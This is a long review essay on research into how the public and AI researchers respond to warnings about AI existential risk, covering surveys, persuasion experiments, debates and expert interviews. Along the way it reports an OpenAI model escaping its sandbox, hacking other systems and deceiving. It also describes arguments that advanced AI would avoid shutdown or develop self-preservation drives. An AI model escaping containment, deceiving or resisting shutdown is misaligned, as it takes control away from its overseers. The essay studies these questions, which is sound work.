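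In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and that immediate harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried about present risks". That description is slightly stronger than these ratings support, since someone may think job losses far more likely than extinction and still find extinction more disturbing.

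These results are good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, which Swoboda and colleagues had already found largely unsupported on other grounds. But participants could give every danger a high rating, so they didn't have to choose between dangers the way a newspaper editor with one front page or a legislator with time for one bill does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The pandemic research suggests that competition is most likely over attention, which these ratings didn't measure. Participants also read only five headlines each, which is very different from months of news coverage.

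### Does talk of jobs lead people on to larger risks?

Trippenbach's team hopes concern about nearer harms will also help prevent catastrophe. After a teenager's suicide, for example, legislators might require companies to test AI systems before release, pay for independent audits, accept liability for damage and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against much more dangerous systems. The team compares this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy security eventually merged into a single cause, "the environment".

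The team admits that this may not happen. Legislators could stop at content warnings or age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving regulators any useful power over the most advanced systems. Campaigners would then need to keep pressing for more.

This argument is about laws, and it could hold even if none of their supporters ever thought about extinction. Helen, the chemistry teacher, signed her colleague's petition mainly because of chatbots and homework. Her reasons hardly matter if the petition leads to independent safety tests, but if it leads to a ban on chatbots in schools, a campaigner worried about extinction has gained very little.

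There is much less evidence on whether talk of near harms changes what people believe about larger ones. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks as well. They graph these ratings but discuss only the effects of the extinction headlines. They have published their data, so another researcher could work out the answer.

Trippenbach's team found that searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025, at the same time as a much larger jump in searches for "AI suicide", and concluded that the two increases were connected. If so, some people who read about a teenager's death may have gone on to look up extinction. The rise was tiny, though, and search totals can't show whether the same people made both searches.

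The closest test comes from the research firm Engagious, which ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that began with familiar problems, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation.

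In the first round, starting with familiar problems did not convince everyone to take catastrophic risks seriously. The script's reason for doing so was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

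This fits the distance view well, because a real event gave people the example they had lacked. It fits the view that doubt is reasonable equally well, because people who had wanted better evidence got some and changed their minds. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that fear makes people turn away, although these participants had agreed to sit through the whole script. In the Clearer Thinking survey, by contrast, longer descriptions of each danger raised concern by only 0.14 points on a 0-to-4 scale, which was not statistically significant. A real incident may persuade people more than extra detail about a hypothetical one.

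But Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other parts between rounds. For example, the second script acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Every group that heard about the incident had also heard about jobs and children first, so the tests can't show whether the familiar problems helped. An experiment could settle this by giving one group the near harms first, a second group only the incident and the catastrophic risks, and a third group neither.

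### Whether to state the danger plainly

Trippenbach and colleagues would lead with concrete harms, such as those to jobs and children. They think a popular movement built specifically around catastrophic risk would be difficult and perhaps counterproductive. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, takes nearly the opposite view. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people who fear extinction to say so plainly and often, especially if they work in politics.

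Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. They still toned down their message, and the boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years.

In the online discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues against leading with a milder concern than the speaker's real one. The milder concern often isn't more popular, it uses up time with people who matter, and it confuses listeners who are trying to understand the situation. It can also make enemies of people who share the larger fear but disagree about the smaller issue. Listeners can often tell when someone is holding something back. He approves of saying "On my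 model, this is your most likely cause of death", and objects when someone who believes that talks only about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

Soares's advice applies to what a speaker sincerely believes. Someone who thinks lost jobs are the most serious problem with AI can talk about jobs without being evasive. Soares also says that people can speak plainly and still be polite.

His main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they asked for an endorsement, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately but wouldn't do so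 in public. This shows that a blunt message can win over some influential people, though it can't show that a milder book would have won over fewer.

Soares advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, to be much more explicit about extinction. They didn't follow his advice, the legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He argued that politicians treated it as ordinary regulation of a new industry, and that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He acknowledges that the outcome fits both views.

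One commenter objected that speakers shouldn't treat the danger as obvious when their listeners don't, because listeners may feel that the speaker thinks they are idiots. The same commenter thought the dinner story showed which beliefs go over well with officials, not that speaking boldly had made the difference. Soares also suggests answering dismissive people by pointing to the Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies who share the concern. The first Engagious round casts some doubt on this, at least for conservatives and company heads.

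Differences in audience explain some of the disagreement. Soares mostly describes officials and prominent people, many of whom had read a whole book or talked at length over dinner. Trippenbach's respondents were ordinary Americans comparing short messages on a screen. A blunt warning may work well on Soares's audience but badly on Trippenbach's.

The two sides also want different things from their listeners. Concern about jobs or children can justify safety tests and audits, and the Engagious participants supported such measures without fearing catastrophe. Soares thinks nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence. A campaign about chatbots and children seems unlikely to persuade people to accept that unless it eventually brought up the risk of extinction.

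Leading with nearer harms could also make listeners trust campaigners less. Someone who joins a campaign about jobs and later learns that its organisers mainly fear extinction may feel used. Campaigners could test this by giving two groups the same leaflet about jobs and telling only one group that its writers mainly fear extinction. If that group trusts the leaflet less, the result would support Soares's warning that people notice when a speaker is holding back, though the mention of extinction might have put them off instead. A third group, given a leaflet that states the fear from the first line, would help distinguish between these explanations.

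## Does hearing the arguments change the public's views?

Nate Soares disagrees with Trippenbach and colleagues about what campaigners should say, but both expect the right message to change people's minds. Several researchers and campaigners have tested this, usually by asking people about AI risk before and after they read or heard the case for worrying. Most found a small rise in concern. Few contacted people again later, and most couldn't tell whether someone had changed their mind or was just being polite.

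### Blog readers in 2016

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander ran an early test on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. His post announcing it, *AI Persuasion Experiment*, invited everyone to take part, "especially especially people who think it's stupid or don't care about it". The last digit of a reader's birth date determined which essay they read. Four groups read different essays on the dangers of AI, one of which was Alexander's own draft. A fifth group, the control, read an unrelated essay by the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the writers' names, and only about 10% of readers felt fairly sure whose essay they had read.

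Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that readers' overall concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale of 1 to 10. The groups that read about AI ended up significantly more concerned than the control group, but there was no significant difference between the four essays. One essay was about a fifth as long as the others, and several readers complained that it was dry. Style may matter less than writers suppose, or the half-point effect may be too small to rank the essays.

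Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. Readers became slightly more inclined to think that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile (from 6.4 to 6.8) and that a hostile one would defeat humanity (from 6.8 to 7.1). A commenter who checked the data found four people who gave the maximum score to the claims that human-level AI would arrive this century, that it would turn hostile and that it would win, yet rated their own concern at 1 or 2. Another commenter noted that readers were asked in one question to assume no particular effort to prevent the outcome. These four may have expected others to make that effort.

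A month later, about two-thirds of the rise (roughly 0.3 points) remained, and all four essay groups were still significantly more concerned than the control group. But only 2,347 of the original 3,627 people answered the second survey. A commenter asked whether some of the missing 1,280 had found the idea of AI risk "nauseating" and didn't want to think about it any more, and whether their absence could explain the whole effect.

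Alexander replied that dropout couldn't explain the initial rise, because readers had answered both before and after the essay on the same day. Dropout could still distort the result a month later if less concerned people were more likely to leave. The false rise would equal the share who left multiplied by the gap in concern between stayers and leavers. Since 35% left, leavers would have had to be about 0.85 points less concerned than stayers to create a false rise of 0.3 (0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 0.3). This would also explain the difference from the control group only if it happened mainly among people who read about AI.

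If the most worried readers left, the true lasting effect was larger than 0.3. But fear can also lead people to report little concern. Another commenter recalled a school friend who became a climate sceptic because he found climate change too terrifying to deal with. Readers like him would have given low scores and then left. If unease drove people away, more should have dropped out of the four AI groups than out of the group that read about simulations. Alexander published the data but didn't report that comparison.

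The audience was also friendly and well informed. About 60% were already at least fairly familiar with the debate over AI risk, and only 2% had never heard of it. One reader suspected that some people had raised their scores out of politeness and wondered whether the result would hold for someone "less beloved" than Alexander. He answered that the groups weren't as easy to tell apart as critics assumed, because some readers of the Carroll essay had written to say they didn't understand what it had to do with AI risk. This only slightly weakens the objection, since readers of the other four essays could easily tell what the writers wanted them to think.

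### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may grasp human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions. Soares and Kestin reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped evaluate his own talk.

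Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

The median's much larger rise, from 50% to 70%, comes from the way people answered. They chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could take only seven values. Suppose that 45 of the 89 people had started below 60% and 44 above it. The median is the 45th-lowest answer, in this case 40–60%, which counts as 50%. If that one person moved up to 60–80%, the median would become 70%, even if the other 88 people gave the same answers as before.

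The mean is less prone to sudden jumps but has a similar weakness. A change from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points and one from 41% to 59% as zero.

Newcomers to the subject changed most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
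| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is what we would expect if people were learning something. Someone who has known an argument for years has already taken it into account, so hearing it again should change little. The personalized stories about science funding that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested also had the most effect on people who knew little about the subject. In Alexander's experiment, though, the rise among readers with only a little familiarity was 0.8 points, which he couldn't clearly distinguish from the overall rise of 0.5. The Harvard survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just learned a great deal might have decided that they had known very little before.

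Kestin and Soares calculate that the pattern of changes was 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their estimates than if increases and decreases were equally likely. That makes luck a poor explanation, but politeness is still a possible one. They acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to give higher numbers, which anonymous answers reduce but don't remove. There was also no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour with a speaker who thought the danger was small. They also note that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that their beliefs had really changed, although a good speaker's delivery might also make an audience more confident.

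Forty of the 129 people who answered the first survey have no matching second one. Some may have left early, and others may not have bothered to fill it in. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise for all 129 would be about 4.4 points, not 6.4.

### Ten arguments about danger and one about music

The Harvard audience was unusual even before Soares spoke. When the research group AI Impacts asked Americans a similar question, the average answer was 24% and the median was 11%. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 people in total. Each person estimated the risk, read a short argument from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, and then estimated the risk again. One of the arguments is that people could lose control of very capable systems that pursue their own goals.

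In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same estimate both times, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. If the arguments were equally likely to raise or lower an estimate, a gap as wide as the one between 20% and 15% would still appear by chance about 6% of the time.

AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which presented the claim that AI might contribute substantially to making music as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. Two of the ten real arguments did worse than the dummy at raising people's estimates, and people rated only two of the ten as more compelling than the dummy. Some of the change measured in such polls is therefore probably noise, or a response to being told that something is an argument.

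The argument that experts are worried, which campaigners often use, was the least successful of all. A commenter plausibly suggested that this was because the text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, when many participants had started with estimates well above that. Someone who believes the risk is 24% and then learns that experts put it nearer 5% has good reason to lower their estimate, so the argument may have persuaded people the risk was lower than they had thought, the opposite of what its writers intended.

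Counterarguments made a bigger difference. In the first poll, each argument had objections printed underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change theirs. After AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates rose on balance. This fits the view that doubters are responding to reasons, since a few lines of criticism were enough to reverse the result. But the sample of 40 people was very small, and participants may have followed whichever side they read last. The Harvard audience also heard objections, but Soares was there to answer them.

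The answer format also affected people's estimates. People changed their estimates more often, in both directions, when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. They gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons that included "under 1%" and "1–5%", perhaps because the buttons made small numbers seem acceptable. Only two of Harvard's seven ranges were below 20%, which may have led people to give higher estimates.

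### Articles, videos and short texts

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, found a larger shift. It recruited 500 American and Dutch people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and showed each one a news article or video about AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did.

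Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction, before and after seeing the material. The Observatory counted the material as effective if AI moved up a person's list or appeared on it for the first time, and 40% of people met this test. If AI fell or disappeared, the person was counted only as showing no effect, so random changes can add to the successes but never subtract from them. Such changes may be common, since 15% of people in the AI Impacts poll lowered their estimates after reading an argument for raising them. Someone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone could also list AI because it seems like the expected answer, without believing the video.

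Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts for about three minutes. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. He concluded that influencing the public is "highly tractable".

Wilson asked participants how the text had affected them, a question that makes people more likely to report some effect. He didn't ask how concerned they had been beforehand. When AI Impacts asked people for a number before and after reading and compared the two, only 20% gave a higher number the second time. The two studies used different texts, so part of the gap could be real, but the difference in questions probably explains much of it. Twenty of Wilson's participants were his friends and family, who had more reason than most to give encouraging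 answers. He found no significant difference between the effects of his four texts.

### Debates with a vote before and after

In a June 2023 debate in Toronto, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of three points against the motion and names LeCun and Mitchell the winners.

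The three-point shift is a net change, so far more people may have switched in opposite directions than the "only 3 percent" of the audience that Munk Debates (2023) reported in a notice a few days later. Suppose both teams were equally persuasive and each won over a tenth of the other's supporters. The motion would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, ending at 63.6%. The side that starts with more supporters would lose more of them, so this vote is close to what an even contest would produce.

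Opinion shifted much more in an earlier debate, held by Intelligence Squared in 2016, where an American audience's support for the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of AI" rose from 30% to 59%. According to IEET, a technology think tank, the double negative confused people, and some who distrusted AI may have voted the wrong way at first. Also, 29% were undecided at the start, which left room for a large shift. The motion was about AI in general, so the result is weak evidence about views on extinction risk.

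### Comparing the tests

The tests used different scales, so their shifts aren't directly comparable, but their designs are.

| Test | Who took part | Control group | Shift | Persistence | Any measure of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex, essays | 3,627 blog readers | Yes, an unrelated essay | +0.5 on a 1–10 scale | About two-thirds after a month | None |
| Existential Risk Observatory, articles and videos | 500 paid participants | No | 13.5% to 20.3% | Not measured | None |
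| Munk Debates, live debate | People who attended | No | 3 points towards "no threat" | Not measured | None |
| AI Impacts, short arguments | 500 Americans in the main poll | Yes, an argument about music | +1.3 points | Not measured | None |
| Wilson, short texts | 100 Americans, including friends and family | No | 79% said they were more concerned | Not measured | Only stated support for regulation |
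| Kestin and Soares, talk and conversation | 89 of about 180 attendees | No | 50.5% to 56.9% | Not measured | Only agreement that the risk should be a global priority |

The two tests with a control group found small effects, and the figures that sound largest come from tests without one. Hoes and Gilardi's randomized headline experiments also found only a small rise. With so few tests, this pattern could be a coincidence, and an hour with a speaker may well change views more than five headlines do. But the pattern would also appear if some participants said they had changed their minds only to be polite.

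Researchers call this a demand effect. Participants work out what a study is for and give the answers they think the researchers want. Helen, the chemistry teacher, might choose a higher number after a colleague's talk because she could see the colleague had worked hard on it. Comparing her with someone who read about music or simulations doesn't fully solve the problem, because only Helen knows whether her answer is expected to go up or down.

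Ashkinaze and colleagues gave one comparison group stories written by experts, and people who read these could guess the study's purpose as easily as people who wrote their own. If personalized stories still do better, politeness is a less likely explanation. A test of AI warnings could likewise compare a strong argument for the danger with a deliberately weak one of the same length. If both raised concern equally, the argument itself would have had little effect.

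Control groups also guard against regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low answers to be followed by more ordinary ones. If a researcher recruited only people who put the risk below 1%, some would give a higher figure the next day no matter what they read in between. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of people who believe conspiracy theories, checks for this by having some participants chat with an AI system about an irrelevant question, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

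### People who stay away

None of these designs can measure how people who never take part would react. Anyone who can't bear to think about extinction is unlikely to spend an evening hearing about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alexander's readers knew before they clicked on the link that the essays would be about AI risk. If one person in five avoids the subject out of fear, a study of volunteers could miss them all, and researchers might conclude that frightening arguments put nobody off.

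People who think the case is silly, or who have never thought about AI, are probably missing too. The tests therefore best measure how the arguments affect people willing to hear them, and those people show little sign of a backlash. At Harvard, nobody with only a little familiarity lowered their estimate. This counts against a strong version of the look-away view, in which a blunt warning makes most listeners dismiss the danger, but not against the claim that some people avoid warnings altogether.

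Paid surveys do better because people often sign up for the payment rather than the subject, but they still attract particular kinds of people. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory study warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Participants can also quit when the topic appears. Analysing only completed surveys excludes these people, whose reaction is the one in question, so the number who quit at that point is worth reporting as a result.

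### Lasting change and action

Alexander's one-month follow-up is the longest among these tests. Research on other subjects suggests that changes in people's views can last longer when they have a real exchange. Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a study of 2,190 Americans in which a conversation with a chatbot weakened belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Unlike an essay, the chatbot could respond to each person's reasons. But it was arguing against beliefs that available facts contradict, while much of the dispute about AI concerns the future, where a chatbot has fewer settled facts to offer.

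Chatbots have become very persuasive on ordinary political questions too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found that AI systems were more persuasive than even skilled, well-paid human persuaders. The study also measured donations. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Because donating costs people money, politeness is a less convincing explanation for a donation than for a higher number on a survey. No test in the table measured anything comparable.

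Campaigners mostly measure the size of their audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for one paid collaboration and 1.8 million for a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, a review of two YouTube videos about AI, also lists views first in its table of results. A documentary such as Focus Features' *The AI Doc* (2026) could reach people who would never volunteer for a persuasion study, much as *The Day After* did in 1983.

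However, a view may come from someone who stopped watching after ten seconds. The SciShow episode would have the same view count whether it led to 1,800 letters to legislators (one for every thousand views) or none.

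## How AI researchers and forecasters respond to the arguments

Helen, the chemistry teacher, could accept a warning about AI and still teach her usual lessons the next morning. An AI researcher who accepts the same warning may have to conclude that their own work has made a catastrophe more likely, and their income, reputation and friendships may all depend on that work. If people avoid painful thoughts, AI researchers have more reason than most to avoid thinking about these warnings.

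Researchers also know more about AI. Watching AI systems fail at easy tasks for years gives some of them a reason to doubt that AI will take over the world, and watching the systems improve every month gives others a reason to worry. But knowing how to build today's systems doesn't make a person an expert on whether people could control far more capable ones. Some people who thought AI was dangerous may also have avoided the field, and others may have joined it to make AI safer, so comparing researchers with the public can't show how the work itself affects beliefs.

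### Bengio's change of mind

In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Yoshua Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio had never said that, and he explained what he meant in an essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

Bengio began his research career in 1986, and for most of it he didn't think about how anyone might misuse his results. Then he read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that people could lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio writes that he understood the argument intellectually but hadn't absorbed what it meant for him and his career, and he carried on, "somehow looking the other way". He still thought AI research was on a good course and needed only adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

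He also had reasons for staying calm. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and he expected society to enjoy large benefits long before then. Safety measures seemed hard to design for systems that nobody could yet describe. The systems in his own lab were so incompetent that "it was difficult to feel a threat".

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably without any fundamental change in design. He cut his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also accepted Geoffrey Hinton's argument that human-level machines would soon surpass people, partly because computers can share what they learn far faster than people can by talking. In spring 2023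 he signed the open letter calling for a pause. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Time reports that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He compared the experience to learning that "you've been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". He writes in his essay that he often thinks of his 20-month-old grandchild and some days wishes he could brush the subject away.

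Bengio's account gives some support to each of the three explanations: he avoided thinking about the risk, he couldn't feel a threat from such weak systems, and he had arguments for thinking the danger was far off. The order of events is more informative, because Russell's argument came first and had little effect on him. Bengio changed his mind only after ChatGPT undermined his belief that human-level AI was far away.

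A researcher's estimate of the risk can depend heavily on how soon they expect human-level AI. Suppose they think it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it is built. If they give it a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years, the risk over that period is about 1%. If they raise that chance to 95%, the risk becomes 19%. Their estimate is 19 times higher, though they feel no differently about Russell's argument. Evidence alone could therefore explain most of Bengio's change. It doesn't so easily explain why, as he admits, he had never asked himself whether some knowledge might be dangerous.

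Bengio wrote the essay after changing his mind, which may have affected how he remembered the earlier years. A person who now finds a danger obvious may describe their former calm as looking away, even if it was a sensible response to the weak systems of the time. If AI progress had stalled in 2020, Bengio might have remembered the same years as a time when he was right to concentrate on his work.

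The essay shows that a leading researcher can understand the argument for existential risk and carry on as before, but it can't show how common this is, because researchers who read Russell's book and remained unconvinced have less reason to write about it. Hinton reached a similar conclusion, and Bengio says the two of them hadn't discussed it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, saw the same progress and remained a sceptic. Something besides the evidence must explain the disagreement, but it could as easily be a different view of how AI works as a difference in courage. Bengio asks people on both sides, including himself, to watch for self-serving bias.

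### What 97 researchers objected to

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences, and found the other five through informal recommendations. The interviews covered two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, whatever their goals.

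The researchers were split on both arguments. Their common objections to the first were:

- Developers will solve the problem in the normal course of their work.
- Developers will test systems and add safeguards before releasing them.
- Nobody will give a system a goal that leads to such behaviour.
- People also have goals that conflict with other people's, and society copes.
- Control doesn't have to be perfect.

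Researchers mostly responded to the second argument by saying that designers wouldn't build in such an incentive, or that people or other AI systems would supervise the AI. Seventeen researchers worried more about people misusing AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were worse. Many also assumed that somebody else, such as a government or a leading company, was dealing with the problem.

Most of these responses object to particular steps in the arguments, as we would expect from sincere doubters. The assumption that somebody else will handle the risks instead resembles Cohen's implicatory denial, but it may also be a fair division of labour, since a specialist in medical imaging can't work on everything.

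Beliefs about timing mattered here as they did for Bengio. About 75% of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build very general, advanced AI, and 22% said it never would. Almost everyone who worried about the risk believed that such AI was possible. Of 30 people who said at some point that it would never be built, nine also estimated when it might be. The analysts checked four of these cases, and in each one the estimate came later in the conversation.

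### How many changed their minds?

Gates asked 58 of the 97 researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. That percentage is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. Gates also made the question standard only in later interviews. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the share would be 25% (24 of 97). The question covered any change of mind, so a researcher who had become less worried about AI could also have said yes.

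Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Of the 86 people Gates contacted, 82 replied, so dropout is much less of a problem here than in Scott Alexander's blog experiment. They replied before ChatGPT was released, so its release can't explain the effect.

These findings still have weaknesses. Gates asked only whether there had been an effect, so the 51% may include people who became more sceptical. The study had no comparison group, and people who had enjoyed a long conversation might have wanted to please the interviewer. Reports of new actions are a little more convincing than reports of changed beliefs, because an action is easier to remember correctly. None of the people who reported a new action had said in the interview that they were interested in working on AI alignment, the problem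 of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so asking people whether they plan to help may be a poor way to predict who will.

### Tools and agents

Three years later, Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), using nine statements drawn largely from objections in the Gates interviews. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

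Field found that respondents' answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The first group also wanted human-level or better AI sooner than the second group did.

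Concern about the danger doesn't neatly separate the two clusters. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since those figures add up to 120%, at least 20% agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that some people exaggerate it.

Many experts knew little AI safety vocabulary. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always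 just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. This is possible, but the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and calling the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Causation could also run the other way, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to learn its terminology. People who know astrological terms are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but that doesn't mean studying it would convince sceptics. Someone who finds the subject of AI risk frightening might also avoid learning the terms.

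The sample may have strengthened the link too. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, where Field ran the survey. They had learned the vocabulary for their work and presumably joined because they were already concerned. Also, only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part.

A better test would be to teach the ideas to some experts and not others. Field came close to this by randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts. One was by Stuart Russell on the problem of control, one was Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, and one was a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* news story that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction, was the control text.

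Participants rated Russell's text most favourably, but none of the texts clearly changed their views. Among those who rejected what they read, one complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extending a line on a graph into the future. Field suggests that people may be defensive and may also find it hard to revise their beliefs.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, such as a small rise in concern like the one found among the public. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, roughly three times the average effect of fear appeals in health campaigns.

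### Does income explain the doubts?

There is little good evidence that researchers at AI companies doubt the danger more than academics do, as we would generally expect if their salaries made it harder to see. Industry researchers in the Gates interviews were about as sympathetic to the two arguments as academics were, and those in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts were more worried than academics. In Field's survey, industry researchers were slightly more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (an average of 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics), but only about 18 of them took part.

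These comparisons can't rule out self-interest. Academics also depend on AI for grants, prestige and future jobs, and company researchers may worry more because they see the newest systems first. Income could also affect the safety researchers, who averaged only 1.57 on the same question, since their jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

A fairer test would follow the same people as their circumstances changed. If researchers became calmer soon after joining an AI company, or more alarmed soon after receiving a safety grant, that would be much better evidence than a difference between groups. Even then, someone might have changed jobs because their views were already changing.

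### Eight weeks of argument

Most of the people studied so far spent an hour or less on the subject. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people argue about AI risk for eight weeks. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) calls this project an adversarial collaboration because opponents worked together to find the source of their disagreement.

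The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events, and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community, which has long worried about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls.

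| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

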